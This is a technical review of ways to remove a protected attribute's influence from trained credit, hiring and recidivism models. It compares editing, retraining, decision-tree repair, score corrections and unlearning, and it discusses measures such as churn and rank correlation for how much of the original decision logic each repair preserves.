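Editing differs from retraining in two ways: it uses a penalty, and it starts from trained weights. The 2025 study of the relationship between procedural and distributive fairness helps to separate them, because it applied a penalty to networks that started from random weights. For each person, it found the most similar person of the other group and penalised differences between the two sets of gradients. Six real data sets appear in both studies. The losses are again in percentage points:

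| Data set | Retraining without flagged features | Editing | Penalty from a random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Bank | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| COMPAS | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Default | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| KDD | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| LSAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Training with a penalty lowered accuracy about as much when it started from random weights as when it started from trained weights, which suggests that the penalty causes most of the drop. But the two penalties differ, and the one in the 2025 study covers every feature, flagged or not, so it may restrict the network more.

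Research on image recognition shows that the weights a model starts from can also matter. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on half of a set of images and then continued on the full set. They compared these with networks trained on the full set from random weights. Both had similar errors on the training images, but the continued networks did worse on new images. A simple three-layer network reached 36.1% accuracy when continued and 39.4% when trained afresh. Continuing did little harm to logistic regression, which reached 33.3% when continued and 33.8% when trained afresh.

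Later studies found ways to avoid this. Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, continued training an image classifier after adding 30 new classes to its original 70. Without other changes, it learned more slowly than a network trained from scratch and ended up less accurate. When they first shrank all its weights to 40% of their size and added a little random noise, it learned faster and ended up more accurate than the network trained from scratch. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that restarting the learning rate, which sets how far each iteration moves the weights, also closes the gap for networks first trained on a small subset of the data.

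The findings of all three studies may not apply to Wang and colleagues' method, because the studies gave the network more data, whereas Wang and colleagues kept the data and changed the loss. At least in image recognition, though, continued training does worse than training from scratch only under some settings, and a model owner who finds that an edit lowers accuracy too much can try several things before abandoning the edit.

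### How close the edited model stayed to the original

Wang and colleagues say that the edited model's logic "tends to be more faithful" to the original than the retrained model's. Their evidence is one set of pictures for the Default data. They reduced the 23 features to two using principal component analysis, which combines features into a few new axes that capture as much of the variation as possible. They then drew the regions in which each network predicts a favourable or an unfavourable outcome. The edited network's boundary between these regions looks much like the original's, while the retrained network's boundary has changed significantly on the left side.

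Default is the easiest case for this claim. The test flagged only "sex" in every run, no other feature correlates with it by more than 0.10, and both repairs lost just 0.2 points of accuracy. A data set such as KDD, with 5.5 flagged features on average, would have been a harder test. A two-dimensional plot also leaves out much of the information in 23 features and does not show how many people fall in the area where the boundary moved. The researchers do not report how often either repaired network agrees with the original or how similar the networks' attributions are, though both would be better measures of faithfulness.

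Even the change in the retrained network's boundary may have little to do with deleting the sex feature. Retraining starts from new random weights, which can change a network's predictions even when the data are identical, especially in regions where the data include few people. Wang and colleagues did not also retrain the network with all 23 features, which would have shown how much of the change comes from the new weights alone.

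The accuracy figures give a lower limit on churn, because a network whose accuracy falls by 3 percentage points must have changed at least 3% of its decisions. On the Dutch census, editing therefore changed at least 3.0% of the decisions on the test records, or about 360 people, and retraining changed at least 1.7%, or about 205. The true figures could be much higher, because decisions that change from wrong to right offset those that change from right to wrong. Retraining may still have changed more decisions than editing, but editing cannot have left the original decisions nearly intact where it lowered accuracy by several points.

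A short edit plausibly still changes a network less than retraining does, because it starts from the original weights. But closing the accuracy gap might remove that advantage. When Ash and Adams varied the training settings, they found networks trained further from earlier weights that did as well on new images as networks trained from scratch, but the final weights of these networks correlated little with their starting weights. This is only indirect evidence about decision logic, because weights can change a lot without changing the decisions. An owner who tunes an edit until it matches the accuracy of retraining should therefore check again how closely the edited model follows the original.

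## Repairing readable rules and final decisions

The gradient penalty adjusts all of a network's weights at once, and its formula does not include the original model. Other edits change only a part of the model that people can read, such as one branch of a decision tree, or leave the model unchanged and correct its scores. Some also limit how many decisions may change. But many of these edits aim for equal outcomes between groups, which a model can reach while still relying on the flagged feature.

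### Changing the answers in a decision tree

A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of questions, and each path through the questions ends in a decision. Zhang, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests*, present FairRepair, a program that reverses the decisions on some paths until the groups' approval rates are close enough. The owner chooses a threshold c, such as 0.8, and the lower approval rate must be at least c times the higher one. With sex as the protected attribute, the program works as follows:

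1. List every path, such as "female, over 50, highly educated: approve". Split any path that does not mention sex into one path for men and one for women, and count the share of people p(i) on each path i.
2. Calculate the smallest share of people whose decision has to change. If men and women make up shares p(m) and p(f) of the applicants and have approval rates r(m) and r(f), this means finding new rates x(m) and x(f) that meet the threshold and minimise p(m) × |x(m) − r(m)| + p(f) × |x(f) − r(f)|.
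3. Give each path a variable X(i), which is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Pass the variables to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic conditions.
4. If no values satisfy the conditions, split a path with a further question, such as one about age, and try again.

The solver has to meet the threshold and a limit on changed decisions:

Σ over paths i of p(i) × [1 if X(i) differs from the original decision, otherwise 0] ≤ α × smallest possible share

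The owner chooses α, which must be above 1. Among the solutions, the solver looks for one that changes as few paths as possible.

Suppose a tree approves 25 of 50 men and 15 of 50 women, and c is 0.8. Approving five more women would be enough, because 40% is 0.8 times the men's 50%. But a repair can reverse only whole paths. If the 35 rejected women are on paths with 4, 8 and 23 women, and the approved men all share one path, the best repair is to approve the path with 8. This changes eight decisions, 1.6 times the minimum of five, so with α at 1.2 the solver finds no solution, and FairRepair must split a path.

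FairRepair provably finds a repair whenever one exists, and changes at most α times as many decisions as the best possible repair. This guarantee applies to the records the owner supplies, and new applicants may differ from them.

In tests on Adult and German Credit, with α between 1.05 and 2, every repaired model met its threshold and stayed within the limit. No single tree needed extra questions. A tree for the full Adult data took under five minutes to repair, and a random forest, which takes a majority vote among many trees (here 30), took up to half an hour. These are the accuracies of single trees at the strictest threshold, 0.95:

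| Data set | Protected attribute | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Race | 96.3% | 94.8% |
| Adult | Sex | 96.3% | 90.5% |
| German | Sex and marital status | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| German | Foreign worker | 93.9% | 91.7% |

FairRepair's starting accuracies are too high to be accuracies on new people. The neural network in the nine-data-set comparison was 85.1% accurate on held-out Adult records. FairRepair's trees learned from 80% of the records, and a tree that memorised all of those and classified 81% of the rest correctly would be about 96% accurate overall. The published accuracies therefore probably include the training records.

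This also affects how much accuracy the repair appears to lose. To equalise the rates of favourable predictions for men and women on Adult, FairRepair raised the women's rate from 11.3% to 29.3% and left the men's at about 31%. Women make up about a third of the records, so about 6% of all decisions changed, and accuracy fell by 5.8 points. Nearly every changed decision became wrong according to the labels. A tree that has memorised its labels makes few errors that a repair could correct, so accuracy would probably fall less on new people.

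FairRepair left about 94% of the decisions unchanged, but it splits every path in the tree by sex. The repaired tree can therefore approve a woman and reject a man with the same record, even where the original tree treated them alike. Zhang, Beschastnikh and colleagues defend this with an example in which 80% of men have one level of education and 80% of women have another. A rule that uses only education would have to approve everybody or nobody to meet the 0.8 threshold. FairRepair suits an owner who may use sex to equalise outcomes, but not the car-loan lender, which has to stop using sex.

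### Deleting branches from a readable copy

A neural network has no paths to edit, but its owner can train a decision tree to imitate it, using the network's predictions instead of the original labels. This is called distillation. *FairLoop* (Möhrlein, Käppel and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that displays such a tree, lets a person remove unfair questions, and then trains the network further to match the edited tree.

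The tool is for models that predict the next step in a business process, where one attribute can be fair to use at one step and unfair at another. In the researchers' example, a clinic may use a patient's gender to choose between prostate and breast screening, but not to decide whether to offer screening. Deleting the gender column would prevent both uses.

When a person removes a question, the tool can either keep one of the two branches below it and discard the other, or rebuild that part of the tree without the attribute the question tested. Rebuilding is retraining on a small scale, so a proxy can take the attribute's place. The researchers expect the person to notice the proxy when distilling the repaired network, and to remove it too.

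Käppel, Neuberger and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of relabelling the training data in the companion evaluation, *A Human-In-The-Loop Approach for Improving Fairness in Predictive Business Process Monitoring*. One used the edited tree's predictions for every case, and the other used them only where the edited and unedited trees disagreed. They kept whichever lowered the network's accuracy less. Relabelling only the disagreements should preserve more of the original, because it leaves alone the cases that the person's edit doesn't affect.

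They compared the edited network with the original and with a network trained without the protected attributes. The gap is the difference between two groups in how often the model predicts the favourable step.

| Records | Accuracy: original | Edited | Attributes deleted | Gap: original | Edited | Attributes deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening (simulated) | 89.0% | 84.8% | 81.6% | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
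| Loan applications | 82.9% | 82.2% | 81.7% | 0.510 | 0.053 | 0.058 |
| Hospital billing, gender unfair | 92.6% | 92.0% | 91.6% | 0.439 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| Hospital billing, age unfair | 92.8% | 92.0% | 91.6% | 0.478 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| Hospital billing, both unfair | 93.2% | 92.3% | 91.6% | 0.877 | 0.005 | 0.012 |

Editing lost less accuracy than deletion every time. It avoided 3.2 of the 7.4 points that deletion lost on cancer screening, and between 0.4 and 0.7 points elsewhere. Some loss is unavoidable because the researchers measured accuracy against records that contain the unfair decisions. In a further test on the billing data, neither gender nor age had an unfair effect. The distilled tree had no question about either, so the network stayed unchanged.

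The test conditions favoured the method. The real records contained no gender or age, so the researchers added them. In 13,087 loan applications to a Dutch financial institution, they made 70% of the pre-accepted applicants women and 70% of the declined ones men, and labelled this pattern unfair. They added a similar pattern to the final approvals and labelled it fair. They also assumed that experts had already found every unfair branch, and nobody has yet tested the tool with users. The results are good evidence that the procedure can remove an unfair use of an attribute once someone has identified it, but finding that use in a large tree may be harder.

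In the simulated data, the outcome of the unfair decision also revealed the patient's gender, a proxy that an owner could easily miss. As the researchers strengthened the unfair decision, even the network without the gender column became more accurate, because this information about gender helped it predict the next step. In a process with several steps, a case's history can therefore reveal a deleted attribute.

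### Flattening one curve of an additive model

Some models are readable without a copy. A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

For a yes-or-no outcome, the score is the logarithm of the odds. The curves can bend, which makes these models more flexible than logistic regression, but a person can still plot and check each one. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets people redraw the curves on a screen. A user can select part of a curve and level it, move it up or down, draw a straight line across it, or make it rise steadily.

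A doctor on the team used the tool on a model of sepsis treatment trained on the records of 26,564 children. The predicted risk dipped slightly for temperatures between 103 and 104°F, possibly because doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine worked before treating these children for sepsis. The doctor levelled the curve there so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk.

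An owner can remove a flagged feature in the same way by flattening its whole curve, so that everyone gets the same number of points for it. In the employer's model, 50 + 10 × skill + 20 × S, the curve for S is 0 for one group and 20 for the other. Setting it to 10 for both groups gives the same model as averaging S out.

Redrawing one feature's curve does not change the curves of correlated features. Training adjusts all the curves together to reduce the error, but redrawing changes only one stored list of values. The proxy P therefore keeps its weight of zero, and the employer accepts the higher error that comes with averaging out. If the employer had instead trained the model without S, P's curve would have gained weight as a substitute and would keep it until somebody flattened that curve too.

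GAM Changer's levelling tool sets the whole selection to the value at its left or right end, which here would score everyone as a member of one group. The owner can then drag the levelled curve to the average. In a model of log-odds, this only approximates averaging the predicted probabilities, so the owner should check the overall approval rate afterwards.

Some additive models also contain terms for pairs of features, such as sex and age together. Flattening the curve for sex does not remove the influence of sex from those terms, so the owner also has to make them constant across the sexes.

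GAM Changer recalculates the model's accuracy after each edit, for everyone or for a chosen group. It also lists the features on which the people affected by the edit differ most from the full training data. For example, editing the predicted risk for the oldest patients affects more women than men because women live longer. The list could also help a model's owner notice proxies. The researchers tried the tool with seven data scientists from finance, healthcare and media, and found that editing models to comply with regulations was already common.

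### Correcting the scores

If nobody can read the model, the owner can leave it unchanged and learn a correction to its scores. Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, propose this for organisations that have paid experts to validate a model and do not want to repeat the work. Their method, COMMOD, starts from the following problem:

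maximise accuracy, subject to: fairness ≥ τ and share of changed decisions ≤ p

With p = 0, no decision may change. With p = 1, the second limit disappears, and the problem becomes ordinary fairness training.

COMMOD multiplies each person's original log-odds by a factor r(x), which depends on that person's features. A factor of 1 leaves the score as it was, and a negative factor reverses the decision. Because the exact limits are hard to optimise, the researchers replace them with penalties and train the factor to achieve four things together:

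- The new scores should predict the labels well.
- A second model, the adversary, should find it hard to guess a person's race from the new scores.
- The factor should stay close to 1, with a penalty of (r − 1)².
- The factor should depend on a few simple "concepts", each a weighted sum of a small number of features.

Training requires each person's race, but using the corrected model does not.

The researchers tested COMMOD on COMPAS and on data about law students, using logistic regressions as the original models. In one COMPAS example, the correction raised the ratio between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions from 0.60 to 0.78. Accuracy fell from 66% to 62%, and 8% of decisions changed. These figures imply that about 6% of decisions became wrong and about 2% became right.

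The example used two concepts, one that led to more changed decisions, mainly for older people, and one that led to fewer, mainly for people charged with a certain category of crime. An owner can therefore explain to a validation team where the new model differs. But the explanation also shows that the method narrows the racial gap by giving age and type of crime a new role. Although COMMOD limits how many decisions change, the logic behind them can still move away from the original.

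The researchers compared COMMOD with two other methods of correcting existing models and with one that, like COMMOD, uses an adversary but trains a fair model from scratch. They sorted the resulting models into four levels of fairness and compared those with similar accuracy. COMMOD changed fewer decisions than the other methods at each level, though the difference was small at the least fair level, where every method stays close to the original model. On accuracy and fairness alone, COMMOD did almost as well as training from scratch. The comparison did not include a model retrained without the flagged features.

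To reverse a decision, the factor r has to fall from 1 to below 0, whether the original probability was 51% or 99%, so the penalty on r is the same for a borderline case as for a very confident prediction. With a correction that adds to the score instead of multiplying it, a borderline decision needs only a small change, so a penalty on the size of the change steers the method towards borderline cases first.

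#### Staying close to the original or to the labels

Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, tested an additive correction of this kind. They froze a trained model and learned a number to add to each person's log-odds. The training had two aims: to keep the corrected predictions close to the original ones, and to hide group membership from an adversary. It did not use the true labels at all. They compared the result with a model trained from scratch on the labels with the same kind of adversary:

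| Data set | Protected attribute | Original accuracy | Fairness training from scratch | Correction to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Age | 70.55% | 69.80% | 69.77% |
| Adult | Sex | 80.36% | 78.02% | 77.95% |
| COMPAS | Race | 66.29% | 65.88% | 65.84% |

Both methods brought the ratio between the groups' rates of favourable predictions close to 1. On Adult, the original ratio was zero, meaning the original model predicted a high income for practically no women.

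For linear regression, the researchers prove that the two methods give exactly the same model. The errors of a least-squares model are uncorrelated with the features. If y stands for the labels, ŷ for the original predictions and h for the predictions of any other linear model with the same features, it follows that

Σ (h − y)² = Σ (h − ŷ)² + Σ (ŷ − y)²

The last term does not depend on h, so minimising the distance to the labels gives the same h as minimising the distance to the original predictions. This remains true if we add the same fairness penalty to both.

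This limits what an owner can gain by asking for a model that stays close to the original. In the linear case, a fair model trained from scratch is already as close to the original predictions as its level of fairness allows, and an extra penalty on change only weakens the fairness penalty. COMMOD's advantage must come from conditions the proof does not cover, such as measuring change by the number of reversed decisions instead of squared distance, or training that stops short of the best solution.

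### Further training or a cut-off for each group

The fairness of a retrained neural network depends partly on its random starting point. In *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020) trained the same network from ten random starting points on each of three data sets. The standard deviation of the gaps between groups was about ten times that of the accuracy. An owner who retrains may therefore get a fairer or less fair model and see hardly any difference in accuracy.

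They proposed training the existing network further for equal outcomes, and tried several methods. The simplest multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1, repeats this many times and keeps the best version. Another adjusts one layer at a time. A third trains a second network to estimate the gap between groups and uses its gradients to reduce that gap. A version's score is its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on favourable and unfavourable cases) if the gap is below 0.05, and zero otherwise. The score does not include any measure of how close a version stays to the original network.

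On three tabular data sets and a collection of celebrity photographs, the researchers found that further training did significantly better than three methods that change only a model's outputs. But they point out that further training could optimise this score directly, while each of the other methods targeted its own fairness measure.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, reached a different conclusion after a larger and more even comparison. They examined the correction that Hardt co-proposed in 2016, which gives each group its own cut-off. Hundreds of later papers had reported improvements on it, but Cruz and Hardt identify two common mistakes in such comparisons. Some new methods started from a better underlying model, and some had to make the groups' error rates only roughly equal, while the cut-off method had to make them exactly equal.

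They trained 11,000 models in 11 settings, on data sets of 49,000 to 2.3 million records. The main tests were five prediction tasks from American census surveys, such as income and health insurance, with four racial groups. For each task, they combined four types of model with five fairness methods where possible, which gave 20 combinations including the plain models, and trained each combination with 50 different settings. They then proceeded as follows:

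1. For each of the 1,000 models, find the group cut-offs that give the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. Cruz and Hardt call this "unprocessing", because it undoes a model's fairness constraint and makes its underlying scores comparable with those of the others.
2. Choose the single model with the highest accuracy on validation data.
3. For every permitted gap r, find the cut-offs for this model that give the highest accuracy while keeping the groups' true-positive rates within r of each other, and their false-positive rates too.
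4. Compare the results on new data with all 1,000 models as originally trained.

At every level of fairness, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error. On two of the five tasks, the chosen model was ordinary gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. On the other three, it was a model trained with a fairness method, and unprocessing had removed the fairness constraint. An owner should therefore include fairness-trained models among the candidates, since they sometimes produce better scores.

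An earlier proof by Hardt and colleagues gives a reason to expect this result. If a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, choosing a separate cut-off for each group is close to the best any method can do when error rates must be equal across groups. Good models often produce such scores on tabular data. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, so their findings do not contradict Savani and colleagues' results on photographs.

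Requiring exact equality can reduce accuracy substantially, even with the best cut-offs. Each cut-off gives a group one pair of true-positive and false-positive rates, and one group's available pairs may be worse than another's. To bring every group to the same pair, the owner may have to make some decisions at random for the groups that the model predicts better. In Cruz and Hardt's example, allowing a gap of 0.05 makes these random decisions unnecessary.

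#### Equal error rates and the influence of a feature

These results concern equal error rates, which a model can have while the flagged feature keeps its full influence. Suppose the employer's recruiters hired everyone with a recorded score above 70. The model 50 + 10 × skill + 20 × S reproduces the recorded scores exactly, so both groups have a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero. Cruz and Hardt's procedure would make no adjustment, and S would still be worth 20 points.

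The employer could cancel those points by setting the cut-offs 20 points apart, but only because S adds the same amount to everyone's score. Group cut-offs cannot remove the influence of a proxy. In the retrained model, cut-offs 7.2 points apart would offset the average difference between the groups, but two people who differed only in P would still score 12 points apart.

Group cut-offs also require the owner to know each person's group when making a decision and to treat people differently because of it, which can defeat the purpose of removing a protected attribute. Their one clear advantage for faithfulness is that, unless the owner makes some decisions at random, they preserve the ranking within each group and change decisions only for people between their group's old and new cut-offs.

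### Updates that aim for the retrained model

Some edits have the opposite goal and try to reach the model that retraining would produce, without training it. Researchers call this machine unlearning, and one of its main uses is to remove private information from a trained model. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, calculate how the weights should change when the owner corrects or removes features in the training data. One update of this kind is a Newton step:

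new weights = old weights − H⁻¹ × g

Here g is the gradient of the training error on the corrected data, evaluated at the old weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move.

For a linear model with squared error, a single step gives exactly the retrained model. After the employer deletes S, this step changes the remaining formula, 50 + 10 × skill, into the retrained one, 54 + 10 × skill + 12 × P.

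For other models, the step is only an approximation, and it may be a poor one if the feature mattered a lot, because the weights then have to change a lot. Warnecke and colleagues give guarantees for models whose training error has a single lowest point and curves upwards in every direction, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Neural networks do not meet this condition, so the researchers rely on experiments for them.

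The more accurate such an update is, the more fully it reproduces the shift of influence to proxies. It can spare an owner from retraining a large model, but it preserves no more of the original logic than retraining would.

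## Measuring how much of the original decision logic survives

Most comparisons of repaired models report accuracy and the gaps between groups, but not how far each repaired model departs from the original. Wang and colleagues based their claim that editing is more faithful on a two-dimensional picture of one data set. Faithfulness can also be measured numerically in several ways, but different measures can rank the same two repairs differently.

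### Five measures and one example

The employer's original model was 50 + 10 × skill + 20 × S. Suppose 50 people apply, 25 from each group. Each group has five people at every skill level from 0 to 4, and the proxy P matches S for four of those five. The employer hires everyone who scores above 75. It would hire 30 people whether it used the original model, the retrained model (54 + 10 × skill + 12 × P), or the averaged-out model (60 + 10 × skill).

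The employer can compare each repair with the original in five ways:

1. Churn = people whose decision changed / all people
2. Score distance = average over people of |new score − old score|
3. Rank correlation within a group = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs
4. Attribution distance = average over people of Σ over unflagged features j of |new φ(j) − old φ(j)|
5. Coefficient similarity = Σ b(j) × b′(j) / √(Σ b(j)² × Σ b′(j)²)

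The rank correlation, Kendall's tau, is 1 if everyone keeps their place and −1 if the order is reversed. The example leaves out pairs of people whom the original model scored equally.

In the attribution distance, φ(j) is the SHAP score of feature j. The simplest version of SHAP treats the features as unrelated. In a linear model, it scores each feature as its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so P contributes +6 or −6 points in the retrained model.

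The coefficients b and b′ are the old and new weights of the unflagged features, here skill and P. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation puts the weights on a common scale.

| Measure | Retrained without S | S averaged out |
|---|---|---|
| Churn | 8% | 20% |
| Score distance | 6.4 points | 10 points |
| Rank correlation within each group | 0.87 | 1 |
| Attribution distance | 6 points | 0 |
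| Coefficient similarity | 0.92 | 1 |

Which repair is more faithful depends on the measure. Retraining has lower churn because P is still a partial proxy for S. The original model's hiring rate is 80% for people with S = 1 and 40% for the others. The rates are 72% and 48% for the retrained model, and 60% for both groups for the averaged-out model.

A repair that left the model unchanged would score perfectly on all five measures, so an owner should compare faithfulness only between repairs that remove about the same amount of the flagged feature's influence.

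Decision trees have no coefficients, so the owner can compare the rules of the original and new trees instead, for example by dividing the number of rules they share by the number of distinct rules across both. If each tree has eight rules and they share six, the result is 6/10. This measure depends on how the rules are written. FairRepair splits every path by sex, so hardly any of its rules would match the original's, even where it left the decisions unchanged.

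### The same accuracy, different people

Two models can have the same accuracy and approval rates and still treat many individuals differently. Suppose 50 of 100 loan applicants would repay, and two models each approve 50 applicants, rejecting ten who would repay and approving ten who would not. Both models are 80% accurate. They agree on every applicant if they make the same mistakes, but disagree on 40 if none of their mistakes overlap. The gaps between men and women can also be identical if both models divide their mistakes between the sexes in the same way.

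Models that perform equally well can still make different decisions, which researchers call model multiplicity. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two repairs of one biased model. The first repair rejects a man whom the original accepted, and the second accepts a woman whom the original rejected. The repaired models have the same accuracy and fairness, but the first accepts a third of the applicants and the second accepts two thirds.

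Conversely, two models can make all the same decisions using different logic. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that for any yes-or-no classifier there is another that makes the same decisions but has almost any chosen gradients, except close to the decision boundary. To build it, they add a constant to an unrelated function wherever the original answers yes and subtract a constant wherever it answers no. This puts the function on the correct side of the cut-off without changing its slope.

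For example, suppose a lender approves everyone who earns more than £30,000. One model could give approved applicants higher scores the more they earn, and another could give them lower scores the more they earn, as long as all these scores stay above the cut-off. Churn between the two models would be zero, but if the lender also used the scores to set interest rates, switching models would change the rates customers are offered.

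### The change that retraining causes by itself

Neural networks start from random weights, so training one again on identical data usually changes some decisions. Suppose an owner deletes a feature, retrains the network and finds a churn of 12%. If retraining with all the features would have given 9%, the deletion added only 3 points:

excess churn = churn after retraining without the feature − churn after retraining with all features

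The owner should average both figures over several random seeds. The subtraction still won't show which people the deletion affected, so the owner can also train 50 models with the feature and 50 without it, and compare the share of models in each set that approve each person. If 95% of the models approve someone with the feature and 20% without it, that person has lost out because of the deletion. Someone whose share falls from 50% to 48% was about as likely to be approved as rejected either way.

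Some models do not need this baseline. Logistic regression normally has a single best set of weights, so refitting it on the same data gives the same model. The shifts in rejection rates that Andreeva and Matuszyk calculated for car loans therefore come from removing sex as a feature.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how much decisions vary when the method of training stays the same. They define a person's self-consistency as the probability that two models from the same training process agree about that person. If B₀ of B models reject the person and B₁ approve, the estimate is

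self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / [B × (B − 1)]

The measure is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. With 101 models, a value of 0.7 means a split of about 83 to 18.

Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests on COMPAS and measured self-consistency, the probability that two forests make the same prediction for a person. About half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5, so their predictions were almost as arbitrary as coin tosses. These figures imply that two such forests would disagree on roughly a fifth of people or more. On Adult, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, though the forests were less consistent about men than about women.

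Each of these forests used a different seed and learned from a different random resample of the training data, as if the owner had collected slightly different past cases. Changing only the seed should change fewer decisions.

In *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021) also changed the training data. They trained a neural network on 1,000 records, then trained a new one from scratch on the same records plus 1,000 more, keeping all the features. Over 100 repetitions, the new network changed an average of 6.3% of decisions on Adult and 10.0% on Bank. Finding 6% churn after deleting a feature from a model trained on so few records would therefore be no evidence that the feature had mattered. With far more training data, this baseline churn would probably be lower.

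Comparisons of attributions also need a baseline. Black and colleagues trained networks on German Credit that differed only in their random seed or in a single training record. The networks had similar accuracy, but on average they agreed on fewer than two of the five features that most influenced a decision.

An owner can reduce this variation by combining several models. Black and colleagues had groups of ten networks vote on each case and abstain when the vote was too close. On seven data sets, different groups of ten never gave contradictory predictions, and they usually abstained on 1% to 5% of cases, which someone still has to decide.

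The unfairness that prompted the repair may depend on the random seed or the training sample. When Cooper and colleagues combined their models, the differences in error rates between groups became small on most of the data sets. Checking for this before a repair takes less work than checking afterward.

### Whom the repairs affect

Krco and colleagues tested whether different fairness methods change decisions for the same people. On each of five data sets, they trained an ordinary neural network and then applied several methods for equalising approval rates, which they tuned to give similar accuracy and fairness where possible. They measured the overlap between the methods as

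overlap = people whose decision every method changed / people whose decision at least one method changed

The overlap was below 9% on every data set, and below 2% on credit-card default data. It was similarly low for methods that equalise error rates.

This measure is strict because even if four methods changed exactly the same decisions, a fifth that changed different ones would bring the overlap to zero. The methods were also less evenly matched than the researchers intended. On COMPAS, one had an accuracy of 62.1%, while three others had between 69.8% and 73.1%. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from one method making many more mistakes.

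Krco and colleagues also ran each method ten times. In the table, the left figure is the average share of decisions that a run changed, and the right figure is the share that all ten runs changed.

| Data set | Training against an adversary | Re-encoding the data | Group cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11.6% / 4.2% | 11.7% / 2.4% | 8.6% / 8.5% |
| Bank | 8.2% / 1.2% | 8.8% / 7.3% | 3.8% / 2.7% |
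| COMPAS | 16.5% / 1.5% | 24.5% / 3.3% | 16.0% / 13.5% |
| Credit-card defaults | 7.4% / 3.1% | 6.7% / 4.2% | 1.0% / 0.6% |
| Dutch | 20.7% / 13.0% | 25.8% / 4.6% | 18.2% / 17.3% |

Adversarial training uses a second model, trained to predict the protected attribute, as in COMMOD. Re-encoding transforms the features to hide that attribute before training. Both methods produce a new network, and the people affected vary greatly from run to run. Setting a separate cut-off for each group keeps the original scores, so mostly the same decisions change each time.

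The right-hand figures would fall further with more runs, so they are not estimates of how many decisions differ between two seeds. But on COMPAS, most people whose decision changed after training against an adversary had it change in only some runs.

Some changes did not help to equalise approval rates. On Adult, about 15% of the decisions that re-encoding changed rejected women or accepted men, compared with 37% under another method. Some of these changes may be variation that any retraining causes. Most of the methods also did little for people under 26, among whom one sex still received favourable predictions at less than half the other's rate.

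Later work has tried to limit such changes directly. In a COMPAS example by Di Gennaro and colleagues, COMMOD changed 8% of decisions but left a wider gap between the groups than the methods Krco and colleagues tested on the same data set.

#### Reordering people within a group

Churn depends on where the owner sets the cut-off. In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders instead compared how the original and repaired networks rank people. The table gives Kendall's tau within the protected group and then within the other group:

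| Data set | Re-encoding the data | Adjusting each feature | Training against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.81 |
| COMPAS | 0.15 / 0.53 | 0.88 / 0.96 | 0.93 / 0.95 |
| Dutch | −0.01 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.81 / 0.91 |
| Law students | 0.62 / 0.52 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.91 |
| Portuguese pupils | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.73 / 0.68 |

Without ties, a value of 0.78 means that 11% of pairs changed order. Another method almost reversed the ranking of law students, with values of −0.87 and −0.74.

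A changed ranking can be worse or better than the original. After re-encoding on Adult, the AUC was 0.50 among women and 0.51 among men, so the network could barely distinguish high earners from low earners of the same sex. Training against an adversary also reordered people, but AUC rose from 0.811 to 0.834 among women and from 0.826 to 0.843 among men.

The comparison does not include a retrained ordinary network, so some of the reordering may be due to retraining alone. Adjusting each feature is meant to preserve the order within groups, but tau fell to 0.73 for women on Adult. On the Dutch census it stayed at 0.99, which suggests retraining does not always change the ranking much.

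Goethals, Favier and Calders argue that reordering people within a group makes sense only if the bias distorted that order. In their example, women in the data score 10% lower than men with the same education. An employer can correct this by lowering the women's cut-off from 0.50 to 0.45, without reordering anyone. But if past recruiters had penalised only women who took career breaks, the order among women would be wrong and a repair should change it.

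In the employer's original model, everyone with S = 1 gets the same 20 extra points, so removing the bias doesn't require reordering people within a group. Retraining still reorders them because P now affects their scores.

Rank correlation can also miss changed decisions. One way of equalising error rates reverses decisions for randomly chosen members of each group, so a person with a high score can be rejected while someone in the same group with a low score is accepted. Tau stays at 1 because the scores have not changed, but churn would reveal the reversals.

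### Why similar attributions prove little

Popoola and Sheppard argue that no method can certify a model's logic from its inputs and outputs alone. This includes methods that compute attributions, even though attributions seem to measure decision logic more directly than decisions or rankings do. The proof constructs a model that makes the same decisions as an unfair model on real applicants but behaves like a fair model on the records that the explanation method submits. The explanation method therefore gives the constructed model the same attributions as the fair one.

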